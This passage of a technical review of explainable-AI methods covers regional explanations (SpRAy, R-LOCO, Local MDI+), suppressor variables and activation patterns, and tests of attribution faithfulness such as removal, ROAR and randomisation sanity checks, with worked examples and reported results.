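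A person then looks at examples from each group. For the Fisher vector classifier, the analysis found four strategies for "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. The other two relied on the source tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. These two formed separate groups only because the tag appeared at a different place in the shrunken maps, so different groups can reflect the same reason.

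The same analysis produced only one dense group when applied to the original photographs or to the deep network's relevance maps. The four groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures. This could not be seen from its accuracy, since its average precision for "horse" was 80.5%, close to the deep network's 81.6%.

Clustering can only suggest that a classifier relies on a given feature. Removing the source tag from horse pictures and pasting it onto a picture of a car confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag.

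SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use this strip as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the problem.

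### R-LOCO: one explanation per region

SpRAy groups explanations but leaves it to people to describe them. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, calculate an average importance within each group and use it to explain every member. Their method, R-LOCO, starts from the leave-one-covariate-out score, but computes it for each example separately. For a regression task, the score of feature $j$ is

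$$\Delta_j(x, y) = \frac{(y - f_{-j}(x))^2 - (y - f(x))^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $f_{-j}$ is a model trained without feature $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target. The method then clusters the examples by their lists of scores, not by their features. It assigns a new input to the nearest cluster and explains it with that cluster's average scores.

In the switch example, with one cluster for each position of the switch, the result would be:

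| Region | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$ (90% of inputs) | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| $g = 0$ (10% of inputs) | 0 | 1 | 1.62 |
| All inputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

When $g$ is 0, $x_1$ no longer gets any credit, whereas the Shapley value gave it 0.675 at our example input. Amoukou and Brunel prove that, in general, Shapley values give credit to inactive features in models made of linear pieces, even when the features are independent and the values are calculated exactly. They also prove that R-LOCO avoids this if each cluster lies within one piece. If a cluster includes inputs from other pieces, the error grows with their share.

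The drawback is that R-LOCO gives every input in a region the same explanation. For example, inputs with $x_2 = -2$ and $x_2 = 0.01$ both get an unsigned score of 1 for $x_2$. The scores describe how useful each feature is for predicting in that region, which is more specific than average importance but doesn't explain an individual output.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial functions, each of which switches between different sets of features. They counted how many of the truly active features each method ranked at the top, leaving out the features that control the switch. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

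| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by the features instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO over all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Shapley values give inactive features undeserved credit, but this cannot explain most of their low scores in this experiment. The function with linear pieces is $x_1 + x_2$ for one half of the inputs and $x_3 + x_4$ for the other. In the first half, the exact Shapley values are $0.75x_1$ and $0.75x_2$ for the active features, and $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$ for the inactive ones. An inactive feature therefore outranks an active one only if its value is more than three times as large. With all features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the active features would fill about 80%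 of the top two places, compared with 41% in the experiment.

Tests on real data measured how much the accuracy of XGBoost fell when the highest-ranked features were set to zero. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes data set. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond that. Clustering the Shapley values and averaging them within each cluster did not improve on the ordinary Shapley values.

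R-LOCO also misses some distinctions because it uses squared errors. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a function equal to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. If either feature is removed, the best prediction is always zero, so both features get the same score at every input and the scores don't distinguish the two cases. They suggest adding the signed differences between the predictions to the list of scores before clustering. For the product $x_1 x_2$, though, even the signed differences are the same for both features. R-LOCO would rank the two features equally at $(2, 0.1)$, as the averaged gradients do.

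### Neighbourhoods and decision trees

One can build a region around the input in question instead of dividing up the whole data set. Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, look for a neighbourhood in which the model or the data behaves consistently. Their method, ℓ-MCR, then considers all linear models that predict almost as well as the best one in that neighbourhood. They report that, on both artificial and real data, it finds local patterns that average scores miss.

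Considering many models matters when features overlap. In the copy example, where $x_2$ duplicates $x_1$ and the target equals $x_1$, every model $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ predicts perfectly. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error by $2w^2$, which is 0 for $w = 0$ and 2 for $w = 1$. A doctor can learn from this range that good predictions don't require $x_1$ in particular. An auditor who wants to know what one lender's model does would still need that model's $w$.

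In a random forest, the trees themselves supply the regions. The usual average importance for such models, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up how much each split on a feature reduces the variation in the target. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, turn an improved version of this score into an individual one. They use the fact that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear model whose inputs are its splits. For each split $s$, a function $\psi_s(x)$ takes one value on the left side, another on the right, and zero if $x$ never reaches that split. The score of feature $k$ is

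$$\text{score}_k(x) = \sum_{s \text{ on } k} \beta_s\, \psi_s(x) + \beta_k x_k$$

where a linear model, fitted with a penalty on large coefficients, supplies the values of $\beta$. The score for the forest is the average over its trees.

Suppose a tree for the switch example splits on $g$ first and on $x_1$ only where $g = 1$. For an input with $g = 0$, all the terms for splits on $x_1$ are zero, so they give the inactive feature $x_1$ no credit. The final term, $\beta_k x_k$, has the same coefficient for every input, so it could still give $x_1$ some credit. Liang and colleagues include this term because trees approximate smooth trends poorly.

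Local MDI+ was compared with LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, on 12 real data sets. For each method, a new forest was trained on examples that kept only their highest-ranked features, with the others replaced by their averages. The forests trained with Local MDI+ rankings performed on average 10% better on unaltered test data than those trained with LIME or TreeSHAP rankings. In a simulation where up to 50 features were strongly correlated, only Local MDI+ continued to give the top ranks to the features that determined the target. Both tests measure how well a method finds features that predict the target, which need not be the ones that the original forest used for a particular prediction.

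### Who chooses the region

Explanation scores can be averaged over regions of any size, from the whole data set down to a single input. Larger regions give steadier averages but mix more kinds of input. Amoukou and Brunel suggest judging a set of regions by how much the scores vary within each one. In their piecewise linear example, the variance was 0.002 for clusters based on the scores and 0.012 for clusters based on the features.

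Low variance is not enough to determine how many regions to use, because variance reaches zero when every input has its own region. In the same example, the number of clusters hardly mattered. R-LOCO found between 96% and 98% of the active features with anywhere from 2 to 20 clusters. For the function with products, it found from 57% with 2 clusters to 64% with 20, compared with 94% when the method was given the true regions.

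The choice of region can also remove a feature from the explanation. Suppose a lender uses the model from the switch example, and an applicant with $g = 0$ asks which features mattered. Shuffling each feature among all applicants ranks $x_1$ first, with a score of 1.8. Shuffling only among applicants with $g = 0$ gives $x_2$ a score of 2 and both $x_1$ and $g$ a score of 0. The score for $x_1$ is correct, but $g$ scores 0 because everyone in the group has the same value of $g$, so shuffling it changes nothing. R-LOCO gives $g$ a score of 1.62 for the same group, since it compares the model with one trained without $g$ on all applicants.

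A lender that picks the group after seeing the results could therefore choose which of these features to mention. If $g$ recorded something like nationality, the second set of scores would be accurate for the group but would omit the reason the applicant was in it.

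## What an explanation of the model says about the data

An applicant who asks why a lender refused her wants to know about the lender's model. A medical researcher who trains a model on blood values usually wants to know about the disease. If the explanation gives a blood value a high score, the researcher takes this as a sign that the value is related to the disease. This inference can be wrong even if the model is perfect and the explanation describes it correctly, because a model can use a feature that is unrelated to the target.

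Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence a model's output from features that are statistically related to the target. A feature $X_j$ is statistically related to the target $Y$ if knowing only the value of $X_j$ changes the probabilities of $Y$. They propose that an explanation should highlight only features that are statistically related to the target. It may omit some of them, since a model need not use every informative feature.

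### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Suppose a sensor measures a signal $s$ but also picks up noise $d$, and a second sensor records only the noise. The signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ predicts the target without error. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight of $x_1$, although $x_2$ is independent of $y$. $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same example and describe a medical version, in which a model detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A suppressor's weight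 can also be larger in magnitude than the weight of the feature it corrects. If the second sensor recorded $d/2$, its weight would be −2.

The second sensor helps because $x_1$ mixes signal and noise. If $x_1 = 3$, the best guess for $s$ is 1.5, but if we also know that $x_2 = 2$, then $s$ must be 1. So $x_2$ is very informative about the target when combined with $x_1$, even though it carries no information about the target alone. In Kohavi and John's terms, $x_2$ is strongly relevant.

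Feature selection methods disagree about $x_2$. The correlation with the target is 0.71 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so a correlation filter drops $x_2$. A wrapper keeps it, because the squared error is 0.5 with $x_1$ alone and 0 with both features. The next table adds other scores. The gradient and the Shapley values explain the input with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, where $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1.

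| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Rise in error after retraining without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal distribution | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional distribution | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

### From weights to patterns

The last row comes from a transformation that Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models in 2014. The weights of a linear model describe how to extract the signal from the features. The transformation turns them into a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal is present in each feature. For a model with one output, the pattern is

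$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, the output has variance 1, and

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma_x$ gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output. The suppressor, $x_2$, has zero covariance here because the output equals the target. A worse model, $f = x_1 - 0.5x_2$, would leave half the noise in its output, so $x_2$ would have a covariance of 0.5 with that output.

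The pattern can also give nonzero scores to features that the model ignores. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model is $f(x) = x_1$, both features get the same score. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applied the transformation to brain recordings to determine which cortical areas contributed to a decoder's decisions, but the resulting map shows where brain activity varied with the decoder's output, which can include areas that the decoder did not need.

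The pattern is also an average, with one score per feature for the whole data set. In the switch example, $g$ gets a score of zero, as it does with a correlation filter. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same distribution, $g$ is independent of the target, so the condition of Wilming and colleagues would also exclude $g$, even though it determines which feature the output depends on. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in extreme cases all the information lies in the dependencies between features, and they leave a better definition for such cases to later work.

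### Tests with known suppressors

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets to test how existing methods treat suppressors. Each data set contained 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. Any importance that a method assigned to the right half was therefore a false positive. The models were linear classifiers and were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strong.

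The first experiment measured how well each method's scores separated the class-related pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance never rose much above 0.6, however strong the signal was. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The pattern and methods derived from it approached 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only the signal. The errors grew in a second experiment, where the signal appeared only in the corner it shared with the distractor.

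Two neural-network versions of the pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also scored best on explanations of single images. But their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled that image. The benchmark could not penalise this because the correct answer was the same for every image. A method can therefore score well on it while explaining little about an individual prediction.

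Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulation with exact formulas for a problem with two features. The noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first feature contains the signal. The best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

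so it uses the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP then give the suppressor a score other than zero. The pattern gives it exactly zero, as do some methods that average the output over all real inputs with a given value of the feature.

Removal tests also cannot show whether a feature is related to the target, because they check what the model uses. In the two-sensor example, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so a removal test gives a higher score to an explanation that ranks this suppressor highly.

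The formulas assume that the problem is linear and that the suppressor is unrelated to the target, though real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to it. It is unknown how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming and colleagues say in their earlier paper that this is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### A pattern for one prediction

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the pattern to single predictions of non-linear models. It first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the input, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes

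$$a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{near}}\big(x,\; w^\top x\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{near}}\big(w^\top x\big) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when few examples are close. The formula uses the local model's output instead of the true target, because the true target would explain the task and not the model.

Their illustration has two signals, with $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The label is positive if $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The ideal score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\, s_1,\, s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$ the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest component. The pattern is proportional to $(-1, 2, 0)$.

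Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for neighbourhoods of any width, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. Within a small neighbourhood the features are less correlated, so the suppressor is again given some importance. In the two-sensor example, weighting the training points with a Gaussian of width 1 gives $x_1$ a score of 0.67 and $x_2$ a score of −0.33. The scores approach the plain weights in a very narrow neighbourhood and the average pattern in a very wide one. Choosing the width for PatternLocal is therefore a trade-off between staying close to the input and removing suppressors.

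The researchers tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images per task and on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. The artificial images contained T- and L-shaped figures on a noisy background, and smoothing the noise turned background pixels near a figure into suppressors. PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods when the label depended on a combination of two figures and when the figures moved and rotated. With moving figures and smoothed noise, however, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, did as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method on images for which they knew the correct answer. Someone explaining a real model has no such images, so the results may be better than a user could achieve.

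### Decorrelated features and watermarks

Suppressors depend on correlations between features, so an obvious remedy is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations that remove or reduce these correlations, with 16 explanation methods. On average, three of the transformations made explanations almost as good as they are when the noise is uncorrelated, but the improvement varied greatly between explanation methods and types of model.

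The two-sensor example shows one reason why such a remedy can be incomplete. Sphering, one of the three successful transformations, turns the features into

$$z_1 = \frac{2s + d}{\sqrt 5}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-s + 2d}{\sqrt 5}$$

The perfect model is now $0.89z_1 - 0.45z_2$. The second feature now has half the weight of the first, where before the weights were equal. But $z_2$ also contains some of the signal, so its score no longer describes the second sensor alone. The remedy also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

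Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked a broader question: do high scores mainly reflect information about the target at all? They trained image classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs, in three versions:

- In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was evidence for "dog".
- In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal and carried no information.
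- In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

The first kind of model clearly relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second kind scored 0.89 on both. Yet five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of model. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%.

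For the first kind of model, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", so the area where it would appear should also matter in pictures without one. On such pictures, the methods gave that area close to the average importance for the image. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to conspicuous structures such as edges. But they compared only the absolute size of the importance scores, and watermarks can disturb a model trained without them. The third kind of model performed worse on pictures with watermarks, so some of the importance given to them may have been justified.

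A highlighted watermark may not prove on its own that the model learned a shortcut. The evidence is stronger for the source tags in the horse pictures, because a removal test confirmed that the classifier relied on them.

### True to the model or true to the data

Correlated features also require a choice between two kinds of Shapley value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. For credit applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction, it recommends values computed by drawing the absent features from their marginal distribution, without regard to the present ones. Acting on these values changed the model's prediction more effectively. For gene activity data, where the aim was to discover which genes mattered, values based on the conditional distribution identified more of the true features.

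The second result also depended on the model. The researchers used a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. With an elastic net, which spreads the weight over correlated features, marginal values also recovered more of the true features than with the lasso. In the copy example, marginal values give $x_2$ no credit if the model is $x_1$, but give it some if the model is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

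*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) takes a firmer position. According to Wilming and colleagues' summary, it argues for the marginal distribution because the conditional one is flawed. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) uses the same division by purpose as the 2020 paper.

The name "true to the data" overstates what conditional values show. They account for which inputs occur together, but they still describe the model's output. In the two-sensor example, they give the suppressor −0.25 instead of zero. The suppressor's score is $x_1/4 - x_2/2$, so it also changes with the other sensor's reading. *Feature Importance* similarly finds that Shapley values sometimes reduce the distortion from correlated features but do not remove it.

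### Business studies that explain a model to learn about customers

Many researchers draw conclusions about the data anyway. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used one of the methods, 109 of them in leading journals. Of the 150, 42% treated the explanations as facts about the data. These papers typically claimed that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most. One paper used SHAP scores to conclude which factors drive hotel guests' satisfaction.

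Ragodos and colleagues simulated data from a linear relationship with known coefficients. SHAP and LIME often failed to recover even the signs of the effects, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, so suppressors cannot be the only cause of these failures.

For SHAP, the main reason is that a contribution differs from a sensitivity. In the lender's model $3x_1 + x_2$, Ben's below-average income contributed −3 to his score. A researcher who took this as a negative effect of income would have the sign wrong. One remedy that Ragodos and colleagues propose is to divide each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its mean. This gives the correct weight for both Ben ($-3/-1 = 3$) and Anna ($0.3/0.1 = 3$). Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did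 not. No remedy solved the problem completely, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

Ragodos and colleagues, unlike Wilming and colleagues, compare explanations with marginal effects, which describe how the target changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. In the two-sensor example, $y = x_1 - x_2$ holds exactly, so the marginal effect of $x_2$ is −1. Ragodos and colleagues would count a score of −1 for $x_2$ as correct, while Wilming and colleagues would count it as a false positive. A researcher who wants to learn about the data therefore has to say whether "related to the target" means related on its own or related once the other features are known. Neither is the same as causing the target, since adjusting either sensor's reading would leave the signal unchanged.

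### When fidelity to the model is enough

One objection to all these tests is that an explanation of a model only has to be faithful to the model. The model $x_1 - x_2$ does use $x_2$, so an explanation that gave it zero would be wrong. Some benchmarks adopt this standard. For example, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct explanation by changing parts of the input, and $x_2$ is important by such a definition.

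The reply is convincing for people who have to maintain or check the model. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is worse than the 0.5 of a model that never had the sensor. An engineer who saw only the pattern would have no warning of this. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence can help with debugging, but they object that correlated features do not vary independently in real data, so changing one at a time gives limited insight into normal use. Among real inputs, a high $x_2$ does not go with a lower output, because $x_1$ is usually higher too. A broken sensor, however, does change one feature without the other.

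The reply also applies to the refused applicant if she wants to know what would change the lender's decision, but not if she wants advice on changing the outcome that the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that such advice can include suppressors, and that changing them may have no real-world effect on the target. The paper also warns against using these explanations for scientific discovery or to answer causal questions.

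Doctors and auditors need both kinds of information. Wilming and colleagues describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker for this difference. A doctor who sees a high score for sex might conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or might distrust the model because she knows that sex doesn't affect the risk. An auditor could correctly conclude that the model uses sex, but would still have to find out whether it does so only to correct the marker.

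Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both influence the model and relate to the target. This would protect the doctor from the first mistake, but it would hide from the auditor that the model uses sex at all. Showing the two scores side by side avoids this. A doctor who saw that the patient's sex had a high influence on the output but no relation to the disease would ask what the model uses it for.

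## How far individual explanations can be trusted

To check whether a feature matters on average, we can retrain the model without it and see whether the error rises. That check doesn't work for a single prediction, because retraining produces a different model and we want to explain the original model's output. There are also no known correct importance scores to compare an explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we had such scores, we wouldn't need methods for estimating them. Researchers have therefore tested explanations indirectly, by damaging the input, the training data or the model and recording how the output or the explanation changes.

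### Removal tests and unfamiliar inputs

The removal test stays closest to the question, since it keeps both the model and the input, but the values that replace the removed features can distort its result. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from showing the original network images unlike any it had trained on, rather than from losing the information in the missing pixels.

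In a removal test, the model's score may fall steeply because the removed pixels mattered or because the altered picture is unlike the images the model was trained on. *F-Fidelity* (2024) reduces this problem by fine-tuning the model on inputs with randomly removed parts, then never removing more during the test than was removed in fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned model differs slightly from the one that someone wanted to explain.

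Different removal tests can also give conflicting results. A deletion test starts with the full image and removes the top-ranked pixels first, while an insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. According to *EvalAttAI* (2023), explanations that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

A small example shows how this can happen without any strange inputs. Suppose a model's alarm score is 0.8 if warning sign A or warning sign B is present, plus 0.2 if sign C is present. All three are present, so the score is 1. One explanation names A as the reason and another names C:

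| Explanation | Score with only this sign | Score without this sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A test of sufficiency keeps only the named feature, and A does better because it preserves more of the model's score. A test of comprehensiveness removes the named feature, and C does better because B can stand in for A. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, a third common criterion that measures how well an explanation's scores predict the effect of random changes to the input. The choice of test therefore partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful.

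### Retraining after removal

To separate lost information from strange inputs, Hooker and colleagues proposed "remove and retrain" (ROAR):

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.
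4. Compare the result with two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and an edge filter.

If an explanation method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than with the random ranking. On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass) all did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat the controls, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

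This result was striking in 2018, but it is weaker evidence about single predictions than it seems. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the switch example, an explanation that names $x_1$ when $g = 1$ and $x_2$ when $g = 0$ is right for every input. Replacing the named feature with its mean leaves nothing that predicts the target, so the retrained model has a squared error of 1. An explanation that always names $x_1$ is wrong for every input with $g = 0$, but its ROAR score is only slightly worse, with an error of 0.9.

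A correct explanation can also fail ROAR. In the copy example, a correct explanation of a model that uses only $x_1$ attributes the prediction to $x_1$, but removing $x_1$ does not lower the retrained model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as more features are removed.

Hooker and colleagues compared tests with and without retraining on artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 features contained any signal. They removed the other 12 first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held steady with retraining until those 12 were gone, and they took this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But by their formula, the 12 features record the same disturbance that contaminates the informative four. The 12 are suppressor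 variables, which a fitted linear model will generally use to cancel the disturbance. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model relied on them, even though the test with retraining (ROAR) correctly showed that a new model could do without them.

In images, redundancy also favours explanations that highlight whole patches, because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can fill in a missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method was enough to improve its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards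 blurry maps. This bias may explain part of the original result, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested only whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

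The gradient changed substantially in both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to show which areas support a class. Guided backpropagation's pictures hardly changed when random weights replaced the learned ones, even when all of them were replaced. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such methods can't help debug a model.

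For integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, whether the explanation stayed similar after the model's weights were randomized depended on how similarity was measured. A bird remained visible in the explanation after several blocks of layers were randomized, because multiplying by the input copies the input's shape. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero as soon as the top layers were randomized.

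*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later disputed what the check proves, finding that the outcome depends on the task. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the check. They object that the check rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

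$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity close to its minimum. The method would pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they benefit from this.

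Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, it cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers' weights. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer. In their removal tests, which replaced image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients.

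These objections explain why a good explanation might change only partly when the upper layers become random, but not why it should stay the same when every layer is random. The original finding about guided backpropagation therefore still counts against that method. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change when the weights do, but object to ranking methods by the size of that change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the randomization check as a measure of fidelity to the model.

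### When methods disagree

Users often notice a problem without a formal test, because two methods produce different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

One response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to allow. This changes the model, and the explanations may still be wrong, since two methods can make the same mistake. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In the earlier example with two support vectors, the gradient, LRP and the Shapley value disagreed because they explained different quantities, so a majority vote among them would have no clear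 meaning.

Explanations can also disagree because equally good models work differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of overlapping features can be faithful, stable and complete. In the copy example, the models $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ give identical predictions on all real data, but a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other. A ranking that stays the same whichever model training produces must be wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids this error but leaves the ranking incomplete. The conflict does not arise when only one of these models is being explained.

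### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Even for one fixed model, some scores can't answer the questions people bring to them. In the switch example, the Shapley value gave $x_1$ a score of 0.675 at an input where $x_1$ had no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, prove that errors of this kind are general. Their theorem concerns one input and one feature, and has four premises:

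1. The explanation method is complete (its scores add up to the difference between the output and its reference level) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.
2. The user asks how the output behaves when the feature moves within a certain distance of its present value, and the reference includes values further away.
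3. The model could be any member of a rich class. The class must include functions that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Networks of rectifiers with enough neurons satisfy this.
4. The user decides between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the explanation alone.

Let $p_0$ be the user's chance of deciding correctly for the least favourable model with one behaviour, and $p_1$ the same for the other behaviour. The theorem states that

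$$p_0 + p_1 \leq 1$$

No way of reading the scores does better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each, or always answering "rising", which gives 1 and 0.

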